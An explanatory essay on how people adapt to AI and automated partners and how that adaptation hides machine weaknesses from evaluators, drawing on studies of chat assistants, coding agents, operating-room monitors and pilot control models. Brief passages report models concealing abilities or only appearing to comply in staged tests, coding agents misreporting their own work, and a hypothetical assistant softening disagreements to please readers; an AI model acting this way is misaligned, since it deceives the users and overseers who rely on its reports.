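# How people adapt to AI partners, and what that hides from evaluations

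## What it means to accommodate an AI partner

People who work with an AI system for more than a few days start adapting how they work to suit it. Suppose an office manager uses an assistant to turn recordings of meetings into minutes. In the first week, the assistant credits remarks to the wrong speakers and leaves out decisions from the first half hour of long meetings. Two months later, without thinking about it, she pastes in the list of attendees before each recording, cuts long meetings in two, and checks the names against her own notes before she sends anything out. The minutes are accurate, and her director, who sees only the minutes, concludes that the assistant works well.

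The director may be right, but the minutes would look the same if the assistant had made no mistakes and the manager had done nothing. Anyone who evaluates an AI partner has the same problem, because the person and the AI produced the result together and the person has been adjusting to the AI.

Such adjustment is common. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from the spring of 2026. About half contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress toward a goal. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to get past it, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what the assistant lacked, and less often by rewording the request. A language model made these judgments from the transcripts, so these proportions are estimates. Some of these repairs become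 habits. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described breaking tasks into small steps or writing very detailed opening prompts because they had learned that the assistant did better that way. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome for nine months with a voice assistant that depended on particular wordings and handled atypical speech poorly. The participant's way of speaking to the device changed during that time.

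Accommodation is a change a person makes in their own behavior to fit a particular machine partner. The term comes from communication accommodation theory in linguistics, which describes how speakers shift their language toward the person they are talking to. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used it in that sense in a study that placed an AI teammate in 17 student teams for five weeks. Some teams got an agent that challenged quick agreement, and others got one that drew in quiet members. From the first session, students used more social language with the agent that drew in quiet members. With machines, the term has to cover more than language, since people also change what they ask for, what they check and which jobs they keep for themselves.

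Accommodation is a person's adjustment to one particular AI partner. It is narrower than what *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) calls aligning humans to AI, which includes how whole societies adjust to the technology. For example, the manager who pasted in the attendee list because her assistant couldn't tell voices apart no longer had to do so once her company bought one that could.

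### Four things that resemble it

Someone who gets better at writing minutes will write better minutes with any assistant, or with none, so this improvement comes from learning the task rather than accommodating a partner. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) takes up Millot and Lemoine's older distinction between know-how and "know-how-to-cooperate", which includes the ability to work out what the other party expects and intends. The two appear to be only moderately correlated. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models, and found a correlation of 0.34 between their estimated abilities in the two conditions. Because each person worked with only one model, the estimate of ability with AI combines general skill at working with AI and a fit to that particular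 model, and only the fit counts as accommodation.

The separation is even harder outside the laboratory. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. By Claude's own judgment, the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, and about 3 points more often within the same narrow kind of task. Practice could explain the difference, but so could the sort of person who signs up early, or the fact that disappointed users leave before anyone counts them.

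Trust is an attitude, and a poor guide to what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust from reliance, which an observer can see in behavior. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. The manager checks names because she distrusts the assistant on names, but a colleague who trusts it may accommodate it just as much by handing over jobs she used to do herself. The students Nixon and colleagues studied fitted their language to the agent's role at once and kept it that way, while their ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from session to session with what it had done. A questionnaire about trust would have missed the change in their language.

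Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Accommodation can reduce overreliance or increase it. The manager's habit of checking names protects her. If she has also learned that the assistant rarely gets dates wrong and has stopped checking them, that is accommodation too, and she will miss the first wrong date. The usual measures of reliance also miss some accommodation, because they only cover what people do once they have an output. For example, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which counts how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. It would miss cutting a recording in two, which happens before there is any output to accept or reject.

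In formal supervision, an organization gives a named person the authority to approve or stop the machine's work, and usually expects a record. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, argue that AI agents in fields such as medicine and aviation must remain under this kind of supervision. Nobody gave the manager such a role or set aside time for her checks, and no log records them. Formal supervisors also accommodate a system when they learn which of its warnings can wait.

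### Scores, cooperation and aims

A team score measures what a person and a machine achieve together, such as points, accuracy or tasks completed. Most AI benchmarks measure what the machine does alone, and the two results can differ widely. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. In an earlier report in its series, Anthropic looked for the same halfway point in real use and found it at around 3.5 hours when software called the model directly, and at around 19 hours in the chat application. The difference is partly because users split large jobs into steps and correct the model as it works. They also bring it jobs they already expect it to do successfully, an adjustment that no single conversation reveals.

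Riedl and Weidmann give a cleaner comparison, using two models that are now old. GPT-4o alone answered 71% of their questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B alone answered 39%, and people alone answered 55.5%. When people worked with the models, the 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that a model that fails most questions alone can be nearly as good a collaborator as a much stronger one. That may be true, but the gap would also have shrunk if people did more of the work when they had the weaker model, and Riedl and Weidmann do credit people with drawing out the models' reasoning and checking what the models returned.

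A tester who swaps one AI for another also changes how the person behaves, which makes the test harder to interpret. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people worked with a diagram generator that the researchers had set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Riedl and Weidmann suspect that the adaptation is mostly one-sided, with people adapting to models that do not adapt to them, though they infer this indirectly from how regular their results were and offer it as one interpretation.

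Cooperativeness is how well an AI helps a partner reach a shared goal, including a partner who has not learned its habits. The second half of the definition matters most for evaluation. The minutes assistant, for example, may serve the manager well but be nearly useless to the temp who covers her vacation. Computer scientists have treated cooperation as a capability in its own right since at least *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), and they often define it by the range of partners an AI can work with. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) counts achieving goals with a wide range of co-players as part of cooperative intelligence. Research on "ad hoc teamwork", such as *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), studies agents that must collaborate with strangers and cannot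 agree on anything beforehand. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops a questionnaire for a separate quantity, how cooperative a partner seems. A user who has already adjusted to an AI might well rate it highly even if a newcomer would find it exhausting.

Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of something other than what the person it works with wants, though usage varies. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* counts any behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended, including simple misunderstandings. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, reserves the word for systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This narrower use distinguishes misalignment from error. The assistant makes an error if it mixes up speakers at random, but it is misaligned if the manager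 wants a faithful record and it regularly tones down disagreements because its training rewarded text that pleased readers.

An assistant with a conflicting aim might be very easy to work with, while one without such an aim might be clumsy. Shen and colleagues distinguish several senses of what a person "wants", including what the person instructs, what they intend, what their choices reveal and what is good for them. They warn that revealed preferences mislead because preferences adapt, and this applies with some force to people who have spent months adapting to the assistant being tested.

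### Two teams with the same score

A little arithmetic shows how much a team score can conceal. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, and let d, the catch rate, be the share of its errors that the person catches and fixes. Assume for now that the person never spoils a correct answer. The team is right on the p cases that the AI got right and on a fraction d of the remaining 1 − p, so

team accuracy = p + (1 − p)d.

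For example, one team might have p = 0.9 and d = 0.8, and another p = 0.8 and d = 0.9. Over a thousand cases, their results would be as follows.

| Team | AI right | AI wrong | Person fixes | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, d = 0.8 | 900 | 100 | 80 | 980 |
| p = 0.8, d = 0.9 | 800 | 200 | 180 | 980 |

Both teams score 0.98, although one AI makes twice as many errors as the other, so nobody could tell the two AIs apart by the score. The formula is equivalent to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), so swapping the values of p and d never changes the result. But the person in the second team makes 180 corrections, compared with 80 in the first, and the second team's score would fall further if its person stopped checking.

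*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a measure close to the catch rate, "relative self-reliance", which is the rate at which people rightly decline to follow wrong advice. The catch rate d is stricter, because it doesn't credit a person who rejects a wrong answer but keeps a different wrong one. A person's d can also vary from one machine to another, because it depends on whether the person notices the kinds of errors that machine makes. People differ widely in this. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for failures and for the user's skill with AI. Among the most skilled users, 59% of the failures were visible in the conversation, typically because the user pushed back. Among the least skilled, 12% were visible, and most of the other failed conversations looked as if they had ended well.

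The assumption that people never spoil a correct answer is generous. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that on 8.6% of questions, people were right alone but wrong with GPT-4o, and in most of those cases the model's advice had been correct. If s is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person spoils, team accuracy becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)d, and the team does worse than the AI alone when ps exceeds (1 − p)d. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.8, this happens if the person spoils more than about one in eleven of the AI's correct answers.

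Real teams do fall below that line. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In one task it describes, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI scored higher on its own. Spoiling adds a third unknown quantity to the team's score, so the score still isn't a good measure of the AI.

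### What may lie behind a good result

A high team score can hide weak cooperation, where the person makes up for what the AI lacks. It can also hide a conflict with the person's aims, or a decline in the person's own skill that shows only when they work without the AI.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Weak cooperation has the firmest support, because researchers can keep the task the same and change the machine or the partner, as Riedl and Weidmann's two models illustrate. Some studies have measured loss of skill directly. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts for a month became worse at spotting misinformation without it, and mentions a 2025 finding that doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer on their own. The International AI Safety Report still calls the evidence on critical thinking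 early.

Conflict with the person's aims is the least certain of the three. CSIS lists models that concealed their abilities or only appeared to comply, but its cases come from staged tests, so they do not show how often a user's habits hide such conduct in everyday work. There is some reason to expect that the habits would not expose it. The office manager, who has learned to look for wrong names and missing decisions, could still miss that the minutes tone down a quarrel.

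## The ways people adjust to machines

The office manager has changed how she prepares recordings and checks minutes, and she may also have stopped expecting the minutes to record who objected to what. People can adjust to a machine in six ways: they act differently around it, reword their requests, keep to tasks it handles well, check and repair its output, alter its settings or surroundings, and lower their standard for success. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a good result comes from the person has to look for all six. Several appear together in a well-documented case from the 1990s, when a hospital replaced the monitors its anesthesiologists used during heart surgery.

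### A new monitor in the operating room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied the introduction of a computerized monitoring system in cardiac anesthesia. They went to the training sessions before the hospital installed it, observed 25 operations, kept detailed records of 22 of them, and talked informally with the anesthesiologists. They used these records to reconstruct what each anesthesiologist did with the machine and when.

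The new system put on one screen what four separate devices had shown before. Users could open and rearrange windows and choose among views of the same data through layers of touch-screen menus. Lintern and Motavalli (2018), in *Healthcare information systems*, retell how anesthesiologists adapted to it. When the surgeon lifts the heart to feel the coronary vessels, blood pressure can fall rapidly, and the surgeon relies on the anesthesiologist to call out the correct values. Anesthesiologists used to read these off a moving waveform. The new display showed numbers by default, which changed too slowly to keep up. Anesthesiologists learned to extrapolate from them to the true pressure, but inexperienced residents sometimes failed to do so, and surgeons complained.

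After some experimenting, the anesthesiologists found a window that showed all the pressures they needed as graphs on a fixed scale. Opening it took 16 to 30 menu selections, and the system could still cover it while they were doing something else. Then one of them discovered that the layout would stay in place if they reserved screen space with modules that contained no useful information. They learned to do all this during system startup, when they had little else to do.

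Measuring cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps, was still a problem. The anesthesiologist had to open a special window for it, which removed the blood-pressure window. A measurement takes 10 to 30 seconds, and anesthesiologists often repeat it two or three times because a single reading can be unreliable. They needed it most often when a sudden change in blood pressure was the greatest worry. On the old equipment, the measurement had taken one button press and did not affect the other displays.

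Cook and Woods use the term *system tailoring* for changing the device so people can keep working as before, as the anesthesiologists did with the fixed-scale window and the empty modules. In *task tailoring*, people change their own work to suit the device, for example by extrapolating from slow numbers or learning to clear old windows off the screen before an emergency rather than during one.

The extra work fell mostly at the busiest times. When a patient is in trouble, the anesthesiologist has more to monitor and communicate, and so has to operate the display more often (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). *Behind Human Error*, which gives this explanation, uses the researcher Earl Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for machines that help most when there is little to do and get in the way when there is a lot. An evaluation that sampled only routine operations would have recorded most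 of the new monitor's benefits and few of its drawbacks.

The designers were even less able to see those costs. Anesthesiologists answer for the patient whatever the equipment does, so they worked to keep its faults from affecting the operation. A designer who visited after a few months would have found a stable screen layout and a smooth routine. Woods and colleagues call this a paradox, because the users' skill at coping hid the clumsiness from the people who could have fixed it. By keeping to one layout, the anesthesiologists also lost much of the flexibility that was supposed to be the system's advantage. An earlier report on the operating-room study, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, suggests that researchers could study people's tailoring to learn what they need from a machine. The effort the anesthesiologists put into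 one window, for example, shows how much they needed to see pressure change over time.

The computer scientist Les Gasser had classified such behavior differently in 1986, in a study of computing in routine work. *Fitting* means changing how the work is organized to suit a system that doesn't match it. *Augmenting* means adding work to make up for the mismatch, such as verifying and correcting data. *Working around* means using the system in ways its designers didn't intend, or getting the job done without it. The anesthesiologists were fitting when they moved the setup to quiet periods, augmenting when they extrapolated, and working around when they filled the screen with empty modules. Gasser's categories help an evaluator because they differ in how much effort they take. A new order of work may take little extra effort once people are used to it, but they have to repeat a check every time.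 Augmenting is therefore the closest of these to compensation, the extra effort and attention a person puts in to keep results up despite a machine's deficiencies.

### What people avoid and what they rearrange

When people change how they act with a machine, they often also change what they use it for. In cooperative games, for instance, people may take a different role with a different partner. Airline pilots have similarly changed how they use the flight management computer, which can fly most of a route once programmed. Woods and colleagues report that the computer offered at least five ways to change altitude, and that pilots tended to stay proficient in only some of its options. When air traffic control changed its instructions quickly, pilots often switched from the complex modes to more direct control of the aircraft, which they called "escaping" from the computer.

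This behavior improves the machine's record. If pilots switch the computer off whenever they expect it to perform badly, the results from the hours it was on will overstate its ability. A chatbot's success rate could likewise rise for months just because its users had learned what not to ask.

People also rearrange the place where the machine works. *A qualitative human factors investigation of the impact of intraoperative CT-based navigation* (2026) describes how surgical teams adapted to a CT scanner in the operating room. They acquired an operating table with better arm support, and for some procedures they turned the patient around so that the anesthesiologists could reach the airway. For some operations, anesthesiologists began placing a second catheter in advance, in case they needed one when access was difficult. A test of the scanner in that room would also measure the effects of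 these changes.

The staff also learned to deal with the system's frequent bugs, and some became the ones colleagues called for help. As a result, they needed the hospital's engineers and the manufacturer's technicians less often. A manager who counted only service calls might have concluded that the scanner had become more reliable.

### How people talk to machines

People also adjust how they speak. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (2024) compared how people spoke to a smart speaker and to a person in the same room. Both adults and children used longer, higher-pitched utterances with the device. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) notes that in the same experiment, speakers, most clearly the children, raised their pitch further after the researchers staged a recognition failure. This further rise is accommodation in the strict sense, because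 it responds to something the device did. The rest may be a general habit with machines, since people can believe that a device understands poorly before they use it.

Some of these adjustments probably work. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* (2025) found that Amazon's Alexa recognized words less accurately when people spoke fast. Earlier researchers had assumed that people slow down to help the device, but they had no evidence that slowing down helped. If it does, recognition scores from experienced users partly measure how well those users have adapted their speech.

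The evidence on written chatbots is more mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a language model to score customers' messages to human service agents and to a chatbot. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were. The customers who reach a chatbot may differ from those who reach a person, but if they do adjust, they seem to do it to save themselves trouble, and it doesn't obviously help the machine. Zhang and Yu trained a model to recognize what customers wanted, and it did 2.9% better on real chatbot messages when its training examples included curt and elaborate rewordings as well as the original messages to humans.

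Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, asked whether people pick up a chatbot's style during a conversation. She used a measure that compares two probabilities. For a feature t, such as a particular noun or a class of words like articles, the convergence of speaker B toward speaker A is

P(B's reply contains t, given that A just used t) − P(B's reply contains t).

A score of zero means A's use of the feature doesn't affect how often B uses it, and a positive score means B uses it more often right after A has. Blevins applied the measure to real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and, for English, to two collections of conversations between people.

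| Who converges toward whom (English) | Function words | Frequent nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| User toward ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People toward each other, everyday dialogue | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People toward each other, technical support | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

In Blevins's study, people converged on the chatbot about as much as they do on each other, and the chatbot converged on them far more. The conversations used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Blevins suspects that fluent text is enough to trigger people's ordinary, mostly unconscious habits. Her result is compatible with Zhang and Yu's, because a customer can be curt with a chatbot and still adopt its nouns. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that a chatbot's style had no clear effect on the length or style of users' messages in a navigation task.

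Style is therefore a poor guide to how much people accommodate modern chatbots. A user who has learned to supply the attendee list in advance has adjusted a great deal, but these measures of style may miss it. Evaluators will learn more from what people put into their requests and how that changes, for instance after a model upgrade.

### Corrections and instruction files

Software developers leave the fullest written record of how people deal with AI, because the tools they use can save their whole exchange with coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands for them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 such sessions for breakdowns that the developer objected to. They call these breakdowns "misalignment", but most do not involve an AI pursuing its own aims. A language model identified the episodes, then discarded nearly half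 for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample and judged 93% of the episodes in it genuine.

Such objections are routine. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied part of the data, developers objected after roughly 46% of their prompts, though Tang and colleagues cite 41% of turns for the same study. They also report that only 44% of the code the agents wrote in that study remained in the developers' final commits.

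Many corrections just add details that the user left out of the original request. Suppose a developer wants a long list split into numbered pages but asks only for it to be split up, and the agent builds a page that scrolls forever. A human contractor might have made the same choice, so the developer's message about page numbers completes the request. The same message would be a repair if the developer had asked for numbered pages in the first place.

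Tang and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how common each is. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, and the analysis attributed about three-quarters of these to a failure to follow instructions. In 27%, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the request. So about 28% of all episodes were repairs of something the developer had already specified, and about 12% were late specification. The rest are harder to classify. These shares are approximate because the cause labels were among the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' labels 72% of the time.

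Correcting an agent's fault becomes accommodation only when the developer starts to anticipate the fault. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found signs of this in developers' accounts of when they step in and where they want an agent to stop and check with them. Those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want a check when instructions were ambiguous, and those who had stepped in over excess time or cost were more likely to want one when a task ran over.

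An obvious place to write such lessons down is an instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, calls its version rules. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 software projects. About 76% covered how to run tests, 71% implementation details and 68% the project's architecture, while only about 15% mentioned security or performance.

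Most of this looks like ordinary specification, since a new human colleague would also need to know how to run the tests. But an instruction's topic is not enough to tell whether it is ordinary specification or an adjustment to the agent. For example, an instruction to run the tests before reporting success also falls under testing, but a developer may have added it because the agent kept reporting success without running them. In Tang and colleagues' data, 23% of the breakdowns involved an agent misreporting its own work.

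Two findings about instruction files may reflect accommodation. First, the files grow through frequent, small additions, which would happen if developers added a line after each annoyance, though ordinary documentation can grow that way too. Second, the files differ in length by tool, with a median of 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for OpenAI Codex. The difficulty of the programming tasks did not explain the difference. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues attribute it mainly to the conventions around each tool, which would mean that part of each file is adapted to the agent rather than describing the project.

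An evaluator can test each line of an instruction file by asking whether a capable new colleague would need it, and whether a different agent would. If session logs exist, the evaluator can also check whether each new line followed soon after a correction. Researchers already have much of the material for this. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists studies of Cursor rules, of common mistakes in AGENTS.md files and of how instruction files change over time.

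Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less frequent over the period they studied. The agents were improving, but the developers may also have been learning how to ask. Either change could explain a fall in complaints, and even a perfect set of files and logs would not be enough to separate the two.

### Unnoticed repair and falling standards

Everyone who corrected an agent in the coding studies knew they were doing it. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that people often repair a computer's output without noticing. His example in *Artificial Experts* (1990) was the pocket calculator. Someone who is 5 feet 9 inches tall and multiplies 69 by 2.54 gets 175.26, but will tell a doctor "175 centimeters", because nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimeter. The person makes that judgment without the calculator's help. Collins argued that people constantly supply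 this kind of understanding, both when they put a problem into a form the machine can take and when they interpret the answer. They do it so easily that they credit the machine with the whole performance.

The heart monitor fits only part of this argument. The anesthesiologists repaired its output, but they knew they were doing so, as did the surgeons who complained about the residents. The designers were more likely to give the machine too much credit, because they saw the result without doing the repairs. The director who reads the office manager's minutes is in the same position.

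Another device in Woods and colleagues' report, an automatic pump that delivered heart and blood-pressure drugs during surgery, comes closer to what Collins had in mind. In a series of incidents, the pump kept delivering drugs when it should have been off. The display gave little sign of this, and the physicians could not tell that the pump was causing the changes they saw in their patients. They believed it was working and made up for its fault by treating those changes with other therapies, and no patient was harmed.

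It is hard to say how often this happens with AI. Logs are biased against Collins's claim that people fill in for machines without noticing, because they record objections only to errors that users noticed. The least skilled ChatGPT users in Potts and Sudhof's study rarely showed any sign of a failure, but they may have just accepted bad answers. A better test would be to give the AI's raw output to someone who can't fill in the gaps. For example, if a temp who missed a meeting can't act on the AI's unedited minutes, the people who attended were probably supplying what the minutes left out.

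Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, was more worried about people's standards. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he pointed out that a machine can seem intelligent because it has improved or because the person judging it has come to expect less, and that the person may be unable to tell which. He suspected that people often lower their standards to make software seem clever, for instance by treating a search engine as if it knew what they wanted.

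The surgeons did not do this. They needed the correct blood pressure and complained when they didn't get it. The evidence from programming is less clear. In *SWE-chat*, developers who left all the code-writing to the agent, a practice known as vibe coding, pushed back about as often as those who wrote some of it themselves. But their code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by humans alone. They may have settled for less secure code, or they may never have checked its security.

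The clearest documented case of a lowered standard comes from an institution, a medical service that had stopped expecting much of its computers, though it still expected patients to come through safely. Woods and colleagues cite a review of six months of incidents there. When clumsy computer systems had played a part, the service's own inquiries rarely considered how people interacted with them, and concentrated instead on the individuals involved and how those individuals should work around the equipment.

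Lanier was probably right that expectations can fall without anyone deciding to lower them, but the cases don't support his account of the motive. Adapting was often the quickest way for the physicians and pilots to meet their responsibilities. Lower standards can also be sensible, as when someone accepts a rough draft because it arrives in ten seconds. But they mislead an evaluator who measures success only by user satisfaction, because users may have adjusted their standards to the product.

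### What an observer can see

The best method depends on the adjustment, and each method misses something.

| Adjustment | How to observe it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acting differently | Video or direct observation, including busy periods | Work in the head, such as extrapolating |
| Rewording requests | Logs of successive requests | Care taken before the first request |
| Keeping to suitable tasks | Interviews, or a diary of all tasks with and without the AI | Tasks people no longer think of giving it |
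| Checking and repairing | Logs, and a comparison of the AI's output with the version people used | Checks that found nothing, and unnoticed repair |
| Altering settings or surroundings | Saved settings, instruction-file histories, site visits | The reason for the change |
| Lowering standards | Criteria written down before the AI arrived | Standards nobody wrote down |

Logs are easy to collect and cover many people, but they record only what happens inside the software. Tang and colleagues could not see when a developer silently rejected the agent's work or fixed the code by hand. The log showed a resolution in only 9% of their episodes, and in most of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. Where the log showed no resolution, the developer may have repaired the code, given up or decided that it was good enough.

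Interviews can reveal some of what the logs don't record, if people are aware of it and willing to talk. After incidents with the automation of the Airbus A320, the head of safety at British Airways learned that the airline's training captains had quietly developed their own training to prevent such incidents. Yet the A320 pilots he met were reluctant to admit that the design might be at fault. Interviewers may therefore learn more by asking people what they do, or what they would tell a new colleague, than by asking what is wrong with the machine.

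Comparing new users with practised ones can expose habits that practised users no longer notice. The residents who called out the wrong pressures showed how much their seniors had been doing without noticing. But the residents were also newer to anesthesia, so the comparison didn't isolate familiarity with the machine. A fairer comparison would use experienced anesthesiologists from a hospital with different monitors.

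Three adjustments can leave no trace: avoiding a task, repairing something without noticing, and lowering one's standards. A task diary will reveal some of the avoidance, and an outsider who works from the raw output will find some of the repairs. Earlier standards are harder to reconstruct, but old work can help. The office manager's director could mix a few sets of minutes from before the assistant arrived with recent ones, remove the dates, and ask people who were at the meetings to grade them all. If the old minutes get higher grades even though everyone is happy with the new ones, standards have probably fallen.

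## Why different machines can produce the same team result

The arithmetic in the first section showed that two teams can get the same score with very different AIs, but it gave no reason to expect people to adjust by the right amount. Engineers who study how pilots control aircraft have the most complete explanation. When an aircraft starts responding differently to the controls, pilots change their own responses so that pilot and aircraft together behave much as before. For simple tasks, a short equation describes this combined behavior.

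Researchers took a long time to reach this explanation. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes a 1930 report by Cowley and Skan, who thought that the pilot's adaptability made a mathematical study of controlled flight almost impossible. Even if researchers worked out the rules a pilot used to fly one machine, they could not assume that he would use the same rules in another. He would change his methods to suit it, "subconsciously, if not intentionally", and there were too many possible rules to analyze.

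McRuer and Krendel thought the bigger obstacle had been the lack of a theory of feedback. Engineers had one by the early 1940s, and during the Second World War the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin applied it to people aiming a power-driven gun. Over the next three decades, researchers measured how people controlled many kinds of machine and found that one equation covered a surprising number of cases.

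### Three ways a stick can work

In the basic experiment, called a compensatory tracking task, a person watches a screen that shows only an error, the gap between where something is and where it should be. The target moves unpredictably, and the person moves a small stick to keep the error close to zero. Engineers write Yc for the machine's response to the stick and Yp for the person's response to the error.

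Suppose the stick sets a speed, the way a car's steering wheel sets how fast the car's heading changes. In McRuer and Krendel's example, a professional instructor pilot moved such a stick in proportion to the error, after a delay of about 0.14 seconds.

If the stick sets a position instead, the output stops as soon as the stick does. The person's stick movements then followed the error accumulated over time, which smoothed out its quick fluctuations. The delay was about 0.18 seconds, but these data came from a relatively untrained non-pilot, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

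A stick that sets acceleration is much harder to use. A spacecraft with no damping behaves this way, because it keeps turning after the pilot centers the stick. A pilot who responded only to the size of the error would still be turning fast when the error reached zero, and so would overshoot. The instructor pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and so began to slow the turn before reaching the target. This anticipation came with a much longer delay, about 0.43 seconds.

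In the equations for these cases, multiplying a signal by s means taking its rate of change, and dividing by s means accumulating it over time. Multiplying by e^(−τs) delays the signal by τ seconds. Kc is the strength of the machine's response, and Kp is the strength of the person's.

| What the stick sets | Machine, Yc | Person, Yp | Both together, YpYc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kc | Kp e^(−τs)/s | KpKc e^(−τs)/s |
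| Speed | Kc/s | Kp e^(−τs) | KpKc e^(−τs)/s |
| Acceleration | Kc/s² | Kp s e^(−τs) | KpKc e^(−τs)/s |

The last column is the same in every row because the person supplies whatever the machine lacks. If we write ωc for the combined strength KpKc, we get the crossover model:

YpYc = ωc e^(−τs)/s

In words, the output moves toward the target at a speed proportional to the error τ seconds earlier. The number ωc is the crossover frequency, in radians per second. The output can closely follow a target that moves more slowly than this, but the person's corrections have little effect when the target moves much faster. People raise ωc by correcting errors more forcefully.

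The equation is an approximation that works best near the crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel also tested machines that drifted away from the target if the pilot did nothing, and for these the equation held only for movements that were fast compared with the drift. It also leaves out a random part of people's control, which engineers call the remnant. The form of the equation stays the same across machines, but ωc and τ can differ.

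The model helps distinguish accommodation from practice. A person who changes machines has to change the form of Yp, for example from responding to the error to responding to its rate of change. Someone who practices with one machine keeps roughly the same form, while ωc rises with repeated trials and then levels off. Part of that rise can come from getting used to the particular machine, so the distinction isn't perfect.

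An evaluator who sees only the error and the output can measure the product YpYc but can't work out Yc from it, since all three machines are consistent with the same product. Recording the stick's movement as well solves this, because it shows the person's input and the machine's response to it.

### How much reserve is left

Although the form of the product stays the same, the longer delay with acceleration control has a cost. Imagine that the error is swinging from one side to the other. A correction that takes effect half a cycle late will push the wrong way and keep the swing going. Engineers measure lateness in degrees, with 360° to a cycle, so the limit is 180°. The 1/s in the crossover model uses up 90° of this. The delay uses up more, and what remains at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

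phase margin = 90° − ωcτ

Multiplying ωcτ by about 57.3 converts it from radians to degrees. At an illustrative crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the pilot's 0.14-second delay with speed control amounts to about 24°, which leaves a margin of 66°. The 0.43-second delay with acceleration control amounts to about 74°, which leaves only 16°.

The difference in the margins may hardly affect the score. For slowly moving targets, McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for the size of the error:

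(error ÷ target movement)² ≈ ⅓ (ωi/ωc)²

Both sizes are root mean squares, a kind of average, and ωi is the frequency of the fastest movements in the target. The rule doesn't include the delay τ, so if a pilot keeps ωc at 3 with both machines, it predicts the same error for both. The table below uses the fuller formula, which includes the delay but still leaves out the random part of the pilot's control.

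| At ωc = 3 radians per second | Speed control | Acceleration control |
|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | 66° | 16° |
| Extra delay that would keep a swing going | 0.38 s | 0.09 s |
| Error with a slow target (ωi = 1) | 19% of target movement | 20% |
| Error with a faster target (ωi = 2) | 38% | 49% |

With the slow target, an evaluator would probably call the machines equally good. But with acceleration control, a lapse of a tenth of a second would make the error swing back and forth without settling. The faster target reveals some of the difference because the pilot has less time to react.

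Real pilots don't necessarily keep ωc at 3, and an observer might notice other signs of trouble. In McRuer and Krendel's recording of acceleration control, the output followed the general trend of the target but had an almost regular wobble. An observer would see the wobble in the full recording but might miss it with only the average error.

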